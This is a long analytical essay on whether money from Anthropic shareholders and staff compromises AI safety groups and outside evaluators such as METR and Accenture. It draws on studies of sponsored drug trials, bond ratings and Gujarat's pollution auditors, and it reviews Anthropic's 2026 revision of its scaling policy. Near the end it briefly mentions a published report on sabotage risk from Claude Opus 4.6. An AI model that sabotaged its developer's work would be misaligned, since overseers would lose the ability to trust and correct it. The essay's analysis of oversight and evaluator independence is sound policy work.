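A rise in Anthropic's share price no longer makes Moskovitz and Tuna richer, but it increases what the nonprofit that owns their former stake can give away. The nonprofit could end this dependence by selling the shares, though probably not until the lockup ends.

A safety group would probably lose little funding if its findings lowered an AI company's share price. Suppose an evaluator publishes a damaging report and Anthropic's shares fall by 5%. If Good Ventures owned $10.8 billion of those shares and $7.9 billion of other assets, it would lose about 3% of its wealth. If it cut every grant in proportion, a group with a $5 million grant would lose about $145,000, which is unlikely to make an evaluator hide a dangerous result.

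But the group could lose the entire $5 million if its report offended the people who choose the grants, so their goodwill matters far more to the group than the share price. The risk is greater when the donors are Anthropic employees, because a report that criticises the company may criticise their own work or their friends' work.

### Marriages, housemates and former colleagues

Critics of Anthropic often point to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic, and is married to Daniela Amodei. He sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021 (Fortune, 2025). When Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, it disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with her brother Dario, who then worked at OpenAI.

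Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy before he joined Anthropic, so he no longer chooses Open Philanthropy's grants. He still knows many of the people who do, and has described many of Anthropic's employees as "socially integrated into the AI safety community". To his credit, he raised the problem of those employees' donations to potential reviewers himself, but Anthropic would strengthen its policy on outside reviewers by stating whether they may accept such gifts.

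Luke Muehlhauser had a more direct conflict, because he sat on Anthropic's board until May 2024 while leading Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance. If a group had asked him to fund research into whether Anthropic needed stricter regulation, he would have been expected to judge the project on its merits while owing duties to the company as a director. He left the board to concentrate on his work at Open Philanthropy, and nothing public suggests that he ever rejected a proposal because it might harm Anthropic.

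Many others at Anthropic have ties to effective altruism, the movement that supplied much of the early money for AI safety. Transformer reports that Dario Amodei, his co-founder Jack Clark and the philosopher Amanda Askell have signed a pledge to give at least 10% of their income to effective charities. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in February 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. The Amodeis have nonetheless distanced themselves from the movement.

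Good Ventures' return for the year to June 2023 shows how often the same people and organisations appear on both sides:

| Recipient | Amount | Connection |
|---|---|---|
| RAND | $23.8 million, approved for later payment | Jason Matheny, its head, became one of Anthropic's first trustees |
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology | $17.9 million | Page Hedley, who now runs an evaluator, was a research fellow there |
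| Center for AI Safety | $9.2 million | Dan Hendrycks, a critic of Anthropic, runs it |
| Forecasting Research Institute | $2.8 million | Hedley co-founded it |
| Center for a New American Security | $1.5 million | Richard Fontaine, now an Anthropic trustee, runs it |
| Alignment Research Center | $1.25 million | METR began as part of it |

In September 2023, Anthropic named the first five members of its Long-Term Benefit Trust. Four of them led organisations that appear in this return, and all four have since left the trust. The money went to their organisations rather than to them, and Good Ventures funded hundreds of projects, including malaria research and campaigns for hen welfare. But an outsider could reasonably ask whether Anthropic had looked for trustees outside a small circle.

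These ties do not prove that anybody acted badly. Open Philanthropy started funding AI safety before Anthropic or OpenAI existed, when few people cared about the subject. Worry about AI led some people to start companies, others to invest in them and others to study the risks. These people would probably know and agree with one another even if Anthropic's shares were worthless. However, shared beliefs can also make a reviewer less critical, and giving away the shares does not change that.

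### What happened to FTX's grantees?

AI safety groups have already lost a major donor whose wealth depended on one company. Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, set up the FTX Future Fund in February 2022. By September it had committed about $160 million, much of it to work on AI and pandemics. That year FTX also invested $500 million of the $580 million that Anthropic raised in one funding round.

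FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, after customers tried to withdraw money it no longer had. The Future Fund's staff resigned and warned that the fund would probably be unable to pay many of the grants it had promised. A group that had hired researchers because it was promised two years of funding had to find the money for their salaries elsewhere.

The money that groups had already received from FTX might have belonged to its customers. The Alignment Research Center announced that it would return its $1.25 million grant. Effective Ventures, the charity behind several effective altruism projects, later agreed to pay the bankrupt company about $27 million, everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022.

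The Anthropic shares were one of FTX's better investments. Fortune reports that the stake sold for $884 million in 2024 and that the proceeds went towards repaying customers. That sum covered only about two-thirds of the shares, and the rest sold for roughly $450 million a few months later. At the time, investors valued Anthropic at about $18 billion, compared with $1.5 trillion at its stock market listing.

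Jeff Kaufman, who directs a project to detect new pandemics, argues that charities would be unlikely to have to return past gifts from Anthropic employees even if the AI industry collapsed, because the employees, unlike Bankman-Fried, earned their wealth legitimately. He adds that Anthropic sells a real product. A charity could still get into trouble by hiring too many people in the expectation of future gifts.

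Anthropic's donations create a conflict of interest that FTX's did not. FTX's grantees studied AI and pandemics, and nobody relied on them to check whether the exchange was solvent. Some groups that may receive Anthropic money are supposed to scrutinize Anthropic, so a group that planned its budget around gifts of the company's shares could hurt its own finances by finding a serious problem at the company.

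### Do donors avoid groups that oppose Anthropic?

Most Anthropic staff cannot give away the bulk of their shares before spring 2027, so there is little record of what they fund. Transformer quotes a commenter on an effective altruism forum who expected donors from the industry to be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". The commenter also warned that opponents could portray groups that took the money as "something like a lobbying arm of Anthropic equity holders".

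According to Transformer, groups whose work makes Anthropic look responsible, such as those that test models or propose practical rules, may receive a lot of money. Transformer predicts that much less will reach PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international ban on building superintelligence. If Anthropic's employees each gave according to their own opinions, the company's most hostile critics could end up with the smallest budgets even if no donor tried to silence them.

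Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Coefficient has not funded PauseAI US, but Elmore is inferring the reason. Coefficient's staff may believe that protests achieve little, or that a pause would be a mistake. Elmore also has an interest, since her group would benefit if Coefficient felt pressure to support it. Transformer, which published her accusation, has an interest too because Coefficient is its main funder, a fact it disclosed in the article.

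Tallinn's giving shows that owning Anthropic shares need not stop someone from funding the company's opponents, which is evidence against the broadest version of the charge. In late 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund offered MIRI up to $1.6 million to match gifts from others, even though the ban on superintelligence that MIRI wants would be terrible for Anthropic's investors. Tallinn is one unusual donor, however, and thousands of employees may behave differently. Transformer also expects Anthropic's donors to pass over groups that want less regulation and faster development, such as the Abundance Institute. Donors who want AI companies to continue, but carefully, would reject both these groups and those that want a ban, whether or not they owned shares.

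A more informative comparison would be between groups that are equally skilled and equally worried about AI but differ in how harshly they treat Anthropic. If the harsher groups regularly received less money from its employees, the critics would have a much stronger case.

### How independent are the evaluators?

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations that includes METR, published an open letter in November 2026 urging AI companies to choose "meaningfully independent" evaluators to work inside them. In reply, Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, mapped the links between the forum's members, AI companies and the charities that fund safety work. He concluded that billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, that those charities help to create evaluators, and that staff move freely between the companies, charities and evaluators.

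His main example is Page Hedley, who runs an evaluator called Guidelight. Hedley previously worked at OpenAI, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and Longview Philanthropy, and co-founded the Forecasting Research Institute. The 2023 tax return supports part of this account, since it shows that Good Ventures paid for work at all three nonprofits. But Hedley helped to organise the campaign against OpenAI's restructuring, so having worked for the company did not make him reluctant to criticise it. This is weaker evidence that he would be willing to criticise Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI and could benefit from its difficulties.

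Bak-Coleman expected people to reply that some of the billionaires had moved their shares into charities. He thinks this misses the point, because a reviewer needs the public's trust as well as a clear conscience. He asks how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell and a charity called "Carboniferous Giving" paid for the inspectors. The comparison is a fair test of appearances but weaker evidence of bias, since an oil company's charity would presumably exist to help the oil company, while Moskovitz and Tuna's charity worked on AI safety for years before Anthropic existed.

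Bak-Coleman's map shows connections but does not measure influence. A grant of $20,000 and one of $20 million can both appear as a line between two organisations, and a former employee may be strongly critical of the company or still close to it. Few people know how to test the most powerful models, and many of those who do learned at AI companies. A strict ban on anyone with past ties would leave a much smaller and less experienced group of evaluators.

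Bass goes further, writing of METR that "the evaluator is on Anthropic's payroll". That is literally wrong, because METR refuses money from AI companies. He argues that METR's funders depend on other donors who own Anthropic shares, but each extra step between Anthropic and METR weakens the company's influence. The blogger SE Gyges has also questioned whether evaluators are independent, and the British outlet Byline Times has raised similar concerns about a United Nations panel.

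Bass also accuses the same donors of paying for exaggerated warnings about AI. He singles out the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which supports reporters at other news organisations and publishes Transformer. Three days after his post, the Washington Examiner, a conservative news outlet, ran a similar story, *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, in which Crozier (2026) described the groups' backers as allies of Anthropic. That description does not establish how much control Anthropic has, because an ally may share the company's opinions without taking its orders. Tarbell says it accepts no money from companies that develop the most advanced AI and does not currently accept personal donations from their employees, though Coefficient is Transformer's main funder.

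Bass thinks the money makes safety groups too loud, while Elmore thinks it leaves those that want to stop Anthropic short of funds. Both could be right if donors reward general alarm about AI but not demands that would close the company down. Bass argues that frightening articles about AI protect an investment in Anthropic because they make its models sound powerful and may lead to regulation that favours the company, but the same fear could lead to a ban or to rules that cost it billions.

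Critics could test their claims by comparing what a group said about Anthropic before and after its donors' shares became valuable, and checking whether similar groups with other donors changed in the same way. If a group warned about AI in 2016 and gives the same warnings today, the value of Anthropic's shares probably did not shape those views.

### Fear of losing future grants

Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, reported in 2026 that some groups were afraid to sign a statement against Anthropic because they might lose future funding. His report is the most direct evidence that money affects what safety groups say. If he is right, the prospect of gifts was discouraging criticism before most employees could give away their shares.

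His report is second-hand, and the groups have not come forward, which is what one would expect if they were frightened. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many groups there were, which donors they had in mind or whether any donor had threatened them. Some groups may also have disagreed with the statement and found it easier to mention money than to argue with him.

Hendrycks has interests of his own. He has advised xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and a competitor of Anthropic, for only a token salary. His centre also received $9.2 million from Good Ventures in the year to June 2023, so he knows from experience how much a safety group can depend on one donor. He has still criticised Anthropic, which shows that such a grant does not silence every recipient.

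Fear of offending donors could do harm even if it is mistaken. Suppose a group with ten employees hopes for $3 million from people at Anthropic. Its director may decide not to sign a critical statement, although the donors would have respected her for signing. The donors would never learn that she had held back, so they could not reassure her, and they might sincerely believe that their money had no influence. She would have much less reason to stay silent if donors promised several years of funding in advance, at least until the money was about to run out.

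## Does funding change what evaluators say, and which safeguards work?

Researchers don't yet know how often AI money changes what safety groups say. They have better evidence from medicine, finance and American rule-making, where companies have long funded people whose opinions matter to them. In Gujarat, India, economists changed who chose and paid pollution auditors, and measured how much more honest the auditors became.

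### Gifts to nonprofits that advise regulators

American federal agencies usually publish a draft rule and invite comments before making it final. If a pesticide maker comments that a proposed limit is too strict, the agency will allow for the company's interest in saying so. It may take the same comment more seriously from an environmental charity, particularly if it doesn't know that the company gave the charity money last year.

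Bertrand, Bombardini, Fisman and colleagues (*Hall of Mirrors*, 2021) matched comments on federal rules from 2003 to 2016 with grants from large companies' charitable foundations. They found that a nonprofit became more likely to comment on the same rules as a company shortly after the company gave it money. Using software to compare the texts, they also found that a company's recent grantees wrote comments closer to its own than other nonprofits did on the same rule. When those grantees had commented, the agency's explanation of its final rule also resembled the company's comments more closely.

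The timing matters because a company and a nonprofit that had always agreed would presumably agree before the gift as well as after it. However, a company might give more when a rule they both care about is coming up. The gift might also pay for staff to write down what the nonprofit already believed. Even then, the agency would be misled, because it would think it was hearing two independent opinions.

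The same economists estimated in *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (2020) that 6.3% of corporate charitable giving may be politically motivated. By that estimate, politically motivated giving was 2.5 times as large as the companies' spending through political action committees, which fund election campaigns.

These gifts were ordinary tax-exempt grants rather than payments for lobbying. The same pattern might therefore occur even if Anthropic keeps its promise that its Public Benefit Fund will not pay for lobbying. For example, the fund could give a think tank $5 million for research on jobs, and the think tank could then use its other income to comment on an AI rule.

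### Sponsored medical research

Drug companies pay for many of the trials that test their own products. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin, Mintzes and colleagues, 2017) is a review for Cochrane, a network that summarises medical evidence. It combined 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored drug and device studies with other studies.

Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent studies to find that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 out of 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 out of 100 sponsored studies would. If 50 out of 100 independent studies reached a favourable overall conclusion, about 67 out of 100 sponsored studies would. There was too little evidence on harms to show whether the two groups differed.

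Sloppy methods do not seem to explain the gap, since sponsored studies were slightly better at blinding (keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment). But their conclusions matched their results less often, so some of the bias came from how the researchers described their findings.

Sponsors can also choose a comparison that their product is likely to win. Heres and colleagues (2006) reviewed company-funded trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs with one another and found that 90% favoured the sponsor's drug. When olanzapine was tested against risperidone, the drug whose maker paid for the trial came out ahead. A company can get this result without falsifying anything, for example by testing its rival's drug at a poorly chosen dose.

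An honest AI evaluator could still produce a flattering result in a similar way, so it matters who chooses the test as well as who writes the conclusion. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, told a conference in October 2026 that the software around a model can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). An evaluator who tests a model without good software may truthfully report that it failed at a dangerous task, even though criminals with better software could make it succeed.

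### Did the money change anyone's mind?

Donors look for people who already agree with them, so a link between funding and opinions need not mean that the money changed anyone's opinion. A drug company may prefer to test drugs that early research suggests will work, and those drugs should do well in honest trials. Similarly, a donor who believes in careful AI development will give to groups that already believe in it.

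This kind of selection can mislead the public even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose ten equally skilled groups study Anthropic, and four think it is careful while six think it is reckless. If donors pay for ten researchers at each of the four, and the other six can afford only two each, 40 of the 52 researchers will work for groups that approve of Anthropic. A journalist who phones one of the researchers at random will probably hear praise.

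Better evidence of influence comes from cases where the same reviewer starts being paid by someone else. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) examines one such case among rating agencies, which judge how likely companies are to repay their debts. In 1971, Moody's charged the companies it rated, while its competitor Standard & Poor's still charged investors. Moody's gave higher ratings to the same bonds. The difference disappeared after Standard & Poor's started charging companies in 1974.

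After the change, Standard & Poor's raised its ratings only for bonds that were likely to bring in larger fees or were of lower quality. Those are the bonds for which a generous rating would most benefit the agency or the company. This is hard to explain by companies choosing an agency that already agreed with them, because the agency and its methods existed before companies started paying it.

AI safety groups differ from rating agencies. Anthropic's staff do not buy a particular report when they give to charity, and many groups were worried about AI long before those staff had anything to give. These findings show that honest professionals' judgments can shift in favour of the people who pay them, but they don't show how much a safety group's judgments would shift for a donor who wants to hear the truth.

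### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Gujarat requires its more polluting factories to have a private auditor measure their smoke and wastewater. Factories used to choose and pay their auditors, so an auditor who reported illegal pollution risked losing the factory's business, and other factories might hesitate to hire him.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 factories. The economists randomly chose about half of them for a new system and left the rest with the old one. The new system had several parts:

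- The economists assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, which was enough to cover a proper audit.
- Other technicians returned to a random sample of factories and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particles in smoke, but the economists' own measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the legal limit, as one would expect if the auditors had made them up.

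Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the standard. Auditors who worked under both systems at once were more truthful at the factories under the new one, so the incentives seem to have made the difference. Factories in the new system also cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations, with most of the reduction coming from the dirtiest ones. Gujarat's regulator later adopted random assignment.

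Because the economists introduced the changes together, they could not tell exactly how much each one contributed. A central pool might achieve little if factories could still choose their auditors. The factories cleaned up partly because the regulator could punish them once it had accurate readings. No regulator has similar powers over most of the dangers that AI evaluators study.

Smoke is also easier to measure than the risk from an AI model, and two technicians who test the same chimney should get similar numbers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that much of the evidence withheld from readers had several plausible interpretations. A second evaluator could repeat a test of whether a model can break into a computer, or check whether staff followed a safety procedure, and still reasonably disagree with the first about what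 the results mean.

### Disclosure can help or backfire

Many organisations deal with conflicts of interest simply by disclosing them, which can backfire. In the coin-jar experiment by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, advisers exaggerated more after disclosing their incentive. An evaluator who has declared every grant might likewise feel freer to exaggerate because readers have been warned.

Disclosure can also put pressure on the person receiving advice. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people trusted an adviser less after learning about her conflict of interest but felt more pressure to follow her advice, since refusing it could look like an accusation. The pressure eased when somebody else disclosed the conflict or when people could decide in private. A government official who works closely with an evaluator might feel similar pressure, so it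 would be better if she learned about its donors from a public register than from the evaluator in a meeting.

Readers may also overreact. Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) sent American doctors invented summaries of drug trials. The doctors were less willing to prescribe a drug if they read that a drug company had paid for the trial, even when the trial was rigorous. If the public learned to ignore any AI evaluator with a wealthy donor, it would miss accurate warnings.

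Disclosure works better when people can still avoid the conflict. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) found that advisers who could choose whether to have a conflict of interest more often avoided it when they had to disclose it. Evaluators can usually refuse a gift, so requiring them to publish every gift from AI company staff might lead them to refuse more.

### Which gifts do AI groups refuse?

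METR has become stricter about gifts as AI company staff have become richer. In a fundraising appeal on an effective altruism forum, probably from 2025, METR said it was open to donations from individual employees of AI laboratories, except senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts made up less than half of its funding. The rule METR described to Transformer in March 2026 still allowed gifts from ordinary engineers, but METR's practice was already stricter.

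METR now refuses gifts from all employees of the leading AI companies. Its page *Why donate?* says that METR "cannot accept donations made by or at the direction of" them. The page also mentions a report from May 2026, so METR seems to have published the full ban after March 2026, though it may have followed the ban before publishing it.

Without the words "at the direction of", a ban on gifts from employees could have let an Anthropic engineer recommend a grant to METR from a donor-advised fund. But the wording does not mention former employees or spouses. An engineer who left last month with $10 million of shares could apparently give if METR's other rules allowed it. So could a pooled fund that receives money from AI staff but chooses its own grants.

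METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies, though it uses "significant free tokens" from them. Companies normally charge for model use by the token, a unit of text. Evaluators have to use a model to test it, and the company would gain little by charging them for that. However, METR also uses free tokens for research and engineering, and it would otherwise have to pay for those tokens.

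METR has a separate test for staff conflicts, which Bak-Coleman quotes. Staff write down the full details of any potential conflict and how the person contributed to the assessment. They then ask whether "a reasonable person not affiliated with METR" would trust the assessment materially less if METR published all of this. METR tries to mitigate conflicts, and its reports disclose any that remain.

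An evaluator who shares a house with an Anthropic engineer may be sure that this doesn't affect her, but the test is what a stranger would think. The weakness is that METR's own staff have to guess what that would be, and people who know and like a colleague may assume a stranger would be forgiving. METR could ask a few outsiders instead.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR would fail the standard accountants must meet. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that the shared research centre where it works also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would generally have a conflict of interest. The comparison is fair, but a company can replace a conflicted accountant much more easily than a conflicted AI evaluator,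 because there are many more accountants than people who can assess the most advanced AI models.

Other groups' policies vary widely. Epoch AI accepts money from large AI companies, while the Tarbell Center takes none from them and currently takes none from their employees. Transformer reported in March 2026 that the Center for AI Safety, the research group FAR AI and MIRI had no published policy on gifts from those employees.

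The harm from taking company money may also depend on the work a group does. It may be less at Epoch, which mostly publishes data that others can check, than at METR, whose assessments can rest on secret evidence. If MIRI softened its demand for a ban on superintelligence, people would almost certainly notice. The lack of a policy is more worrying at a group that might review a company's safety claims, because outsiders could not tell whether it had turned down a large gift or was hoping for one.

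### Whom will Anthropic accept as an evaluator?

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving six METR employees access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. According to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic looks for evaluators who are expert in assessing the most advanced models and understand how tests can go wrong. They must also be independent, so they should not own equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally.

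Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, the consulting company Accenture, does not fit these criteria well. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced in September that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its evaluation. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better, but that neither existed yet.

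Anthropic's payments are small for Accenture as a whole. Even if the entire $1 billion went to Accenture, it would add about $200 million a year to annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. But the evaluators work for Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, which may depend much more on this one client.

The other business between the two companies is probably a stronger reason for leniency. In December, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture and said about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude. Stanciuc adds that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. If Accenture found that Claude was dangerous, it would have to tell its own clients that it had been selling them an unsafe product.

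Anthropic deserves some credit for admitting the problem, and Accenture has broad experience of how ordinary businesses use AI, which METR lacks. Accenture could put that experience to better use by advising an evaluator that doesn't also sell services based on Claude.

Anthropic chooses which evaluators get access and can limit what they publish. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require METR to remove information in certain sensitive categories, and it decides what belongs in them. For METR's November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect confidential information that could help other AI developers.

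METR could tell readers about the redactions and share its main conclusions about risk, but readers could not check most of the evidence for those conclusions. Redactions had mattered much less in a pilot earlier that year with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where it notes otherwise, the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions.

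METR published at least one finding that Anthropic might have preferred to avoid. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR published the review on 5 November, 13 days before Anthropic priced its shares. This is evidence that METR will disagree with a company in public at an awkward time, though saying that the risk was high would have been a much harder test.

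### The evaluators' own rules

Evaluators have also proposed conditions for working inside AI companies. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) appeared on 18 September, the same day as Anthropic's announcement about Accenture. Its signatories want evaluators to keep full editorial control and accept no payment that depends on their findings. They also say AI companies should not own or govern their evaluators or do other significant business with them, and Accenture would clearly fail the condition on other business.

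The signatories want evaluators to be funded in a way that makes them confident they will still have money after an unflattering report. They would let companies remove sensitive information, but only for a limited time. They also want evaluators to be able to speak promptly to a company's board. This could help the directors elected by Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, who would not have to rely on managers to learn what METR had found.

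Many of the signatories run or work for evaluators, so they would gain if companies had to use more evaluators. They also know from experience how a company can make an evaluator's work difficult. A rule against evaluators doing other business with AI companies would cost some groups money.

The letter recommends a more detailed standard called AEF-1, which the forum published in December 2025. Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, founded and chairs the forum (Transluce, *Governance*). Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, found several gaps in the standard. Its checklist covers staff who work for the AI company while evaluating it, but not those who recently left or hope to join soon. *PNAS*, a scientific journal, asks its authors about the previous 48 months.

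One METR evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic around the time of the November assessment. METR correctly answered "No" to the checklist's question about simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman learned of the talks from METR's own disclosures, which went further than the checklist required. But disclosing the talks didn't remove the evaluator's incentive to please a possible employer.

There is some evidence from finance that the prospect of a job with a company can bias assessments of it. *Revolving doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) studied analysts who left rating agencies for companies they had rated. Before they moved, these analysts gave their future employers more generous ratings than other agencies did, but they did not inflate their ratings of other companies. An evaluator could avoid this problem by not letting staff assess an AI company while they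 are discussing a job with it.

Bak-Coleman also points out that AEF-1 bars an AI company from controlling its own evaluator but not a competitor's. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, became an embedded assessor for OpenAI in November 2026. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, though no public evidence shows that it controls the company. If Anthropic still owns its stake, the standard would require Goodfire to disclose it, and Goodfire might have a reason to be too harsh on OpenAI. A false alarm could also mislead the public.

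### What about money from foundations that own AI shares?

Most of these rules stop at the first donor. METR refuses a gift from an Anthropic engineer but accepts money from several funders with ties to Anthropic's investors:

- The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes much of Jaan Tallinn's giving, has recommended grants to METR.
- Schmidt Sciences is a charity founded by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and his wife, Wendy. Eric Schmidt invested alongside Tallinn in Anthropic's first large funding round.
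- METR also thanks individuals from Jane Street, a trading firm that has invested in Anthropic.

None of this breaks METR's rules. METR also relies on many other donors, so it could probably carry on if one of them left after a critical report. That protection would be weaker if several donors owned Anthropic shares and the price collapsed, because they might all cut their grants at once.

Bak-Coleman asks whether putting a charity between an AI company and its evaluator removes the company's influence, and suggests applying METR's reasonable-person test to funders as well as staff. A reasonable person might not mind much on learning that a small part of METR's income came from an early investor in Anthropic, but would probably mind if the investor's foundation provided most of METR's income and still owned billions of dollars of Anthropic shares.

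The table compares how the main safeguards would deal with three sources of pressure.

| Safeguard | Gifts from AI company staff | Grants from a foundation with AI shares | Fear of losing access to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator owns no equity | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Evaluator refuses employees' gifts | Removes it | No effect | No effect |
| Evaluator publishes its donors' AI holdings | Reveals it | Reveals it | No effect |
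| Donors commit money for several years | Reduces it | Reduces it | No effect |
| Central pool pays, and donors choose neither the evaluator nor the test | Largely removes it | Largely removes it | Removes it only if the company must admit whoever the pool sends |
| Second evaluator repeats some of the work | Helps to catch bias | Helps to catch bias | Helps only if the second evaluator also has access |

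A central pool is the most promising safeguard against indirect money, because it works without anyone tracing where each dollar came from. A foundation with $10 billion of Anthropic shares could pay into the pool but could not reward a friendly evaluator or punish a harsh one. The pool would also reduce the selection problem, since donors could no longer give all their money to groups they agree with.

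However, many existing pooled funds work differently. METR receives money from pooled funds at Longview Philanthropy, which combine gifts from several donors. Longview's staff choose the recipients, and they may share the donors' opinions or hope to keep them as clients. In Gujarat, nobody who paid for the audits or hoped to attract money from factories chose the auditors. An AI pool would need similarly independent managers, or would have to assign evaluators partly by lot.

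AI companies could pay for the pool through a compulsory fee. America already funds its accounting oversight board this way, by charging listed companies according to their size. Anthropic plans to invest $200 million a year in evaluation. If it paid that money into the pool instead, it could support 20 teams at $10 million each. The field may not yet have 20 good teams, so at first the pool might have to spend part of the money on training new ones.

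A government would probably have to make companies join, because otherwise a company could refuse to let in an evaluator it dislikes. Gyges stresses that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it. But a government that wanted its AI companies to beat foreign competitors might prefer lenient evaluators. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including how to pay for them.

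Without waiting for a law, an evaluator could cap its combined funding from donors with large AI holdings at 10% of its budget. METR once set a limit of 50% for funding from laboratory staff. With the 10% cap, an evaluator that spends $20 million a year would risk losing at most $2 million of that by offending these donors, and could plan to manage without it. It would have to ask the foundations that fund it what they own, and it should refuse money from any that won't say.

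## Have AI companies' safety decisions followed the money?

Outside evaluators can report how dangerous a model is, but they rarely learn why the company released it. To find out whether charitable commitments influence such decisions, a researcher would need cases in which the safer choice would probably have lowered the share price. She would need to know who made each decision and how many shares those people owned or had pledged. She would also need to compare their decisions with those made at similar companies whose owners had made no charitable commitment.

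No AI company publishes all of this. Anthropic's record in 2026 is a useful starting point because its leaders made several big decisions in public and the prospectus later showed what they owned. In October, Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, published nine complaints about the company's conduct. Dario Amodei replied with a list of decisions that he said were good for safety and bad for business. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei thinks his examples "far outweigh" Calvin's.

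### The promise to pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its best-known safety promise. The company had described the old policy as a public commitment not to train or release models that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Many people took this to mean that Anthropic would stop if it couldn't build the safeguards in time. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the promise was never absolute, because a footnote let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to build an equally dangerous model without similar protection.

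| | Before the revision | After the revision |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping work on a dangerous model | Promised, except when a careless competitor was close | Promised only in two situations |
| Security strong enough to stop government hackers from stealing a model | Anthropic's own commitment for future models | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| AI that can do an entry-level researcher's job | Anthropic had to explain in writing how it had made the risks acceptable | No longer a threshold |
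| Protection against misuse for chemical and biological weapons | In place | Still in place |
| Public reports on the overall risk from its models | Not required | Every three to six months |

Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic still promises to delay a very capable model if it has a clear lead, or if all its close competitors can show that their models are safe and Anthropic cannot yet do the same. It no longer promises to delay when a competitor with weak safeguards is close behind. Anthropic could lose the most customers by delaying in that situation. It argues that a delay would also do the least good then, because the least careful developers would set the pace. Either profit or safety alone could therefore explain the change.

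Holden Karnofsky led the revision of Anthropic's policy. Mathews and Goldman (2025) reported in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband* that he joined the company to work on the policy under co-founder Jared Kaplan. The chief executive and the official responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Chief executive Dario Amodei and Karnofsky's wife, Daniela Amodei, each own shares worth about $20 billion at the offer price and have pledged most of them to charity. The new policy bars outside reviewers who are related to, live with or are in a relationship with anyone at Anthropic. Karnofsky's marriage would have disqualified him under this rule, but he was not an outside reviewer.

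Anthropic (2026) said it made the change because it often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and because the US government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety rules. It also thought no company could meet the highest security standards alone.

Williams and Freund describe another justification for the revision, which is that the old policy gave Anthropic a financial reason not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold. If it had, it would have had to pay for expensive safeguards or even stop. Anyone who gives this justification accepts that cost can distort a company's judgment of danger.

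On 10 February, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI that can do an entry-level researcher's job, but said that crossing it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out. Two weeks later the company abolished the threshold, which shows why critics were suspicious. In its favour, Anthropic had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which the old policy did not yet require.

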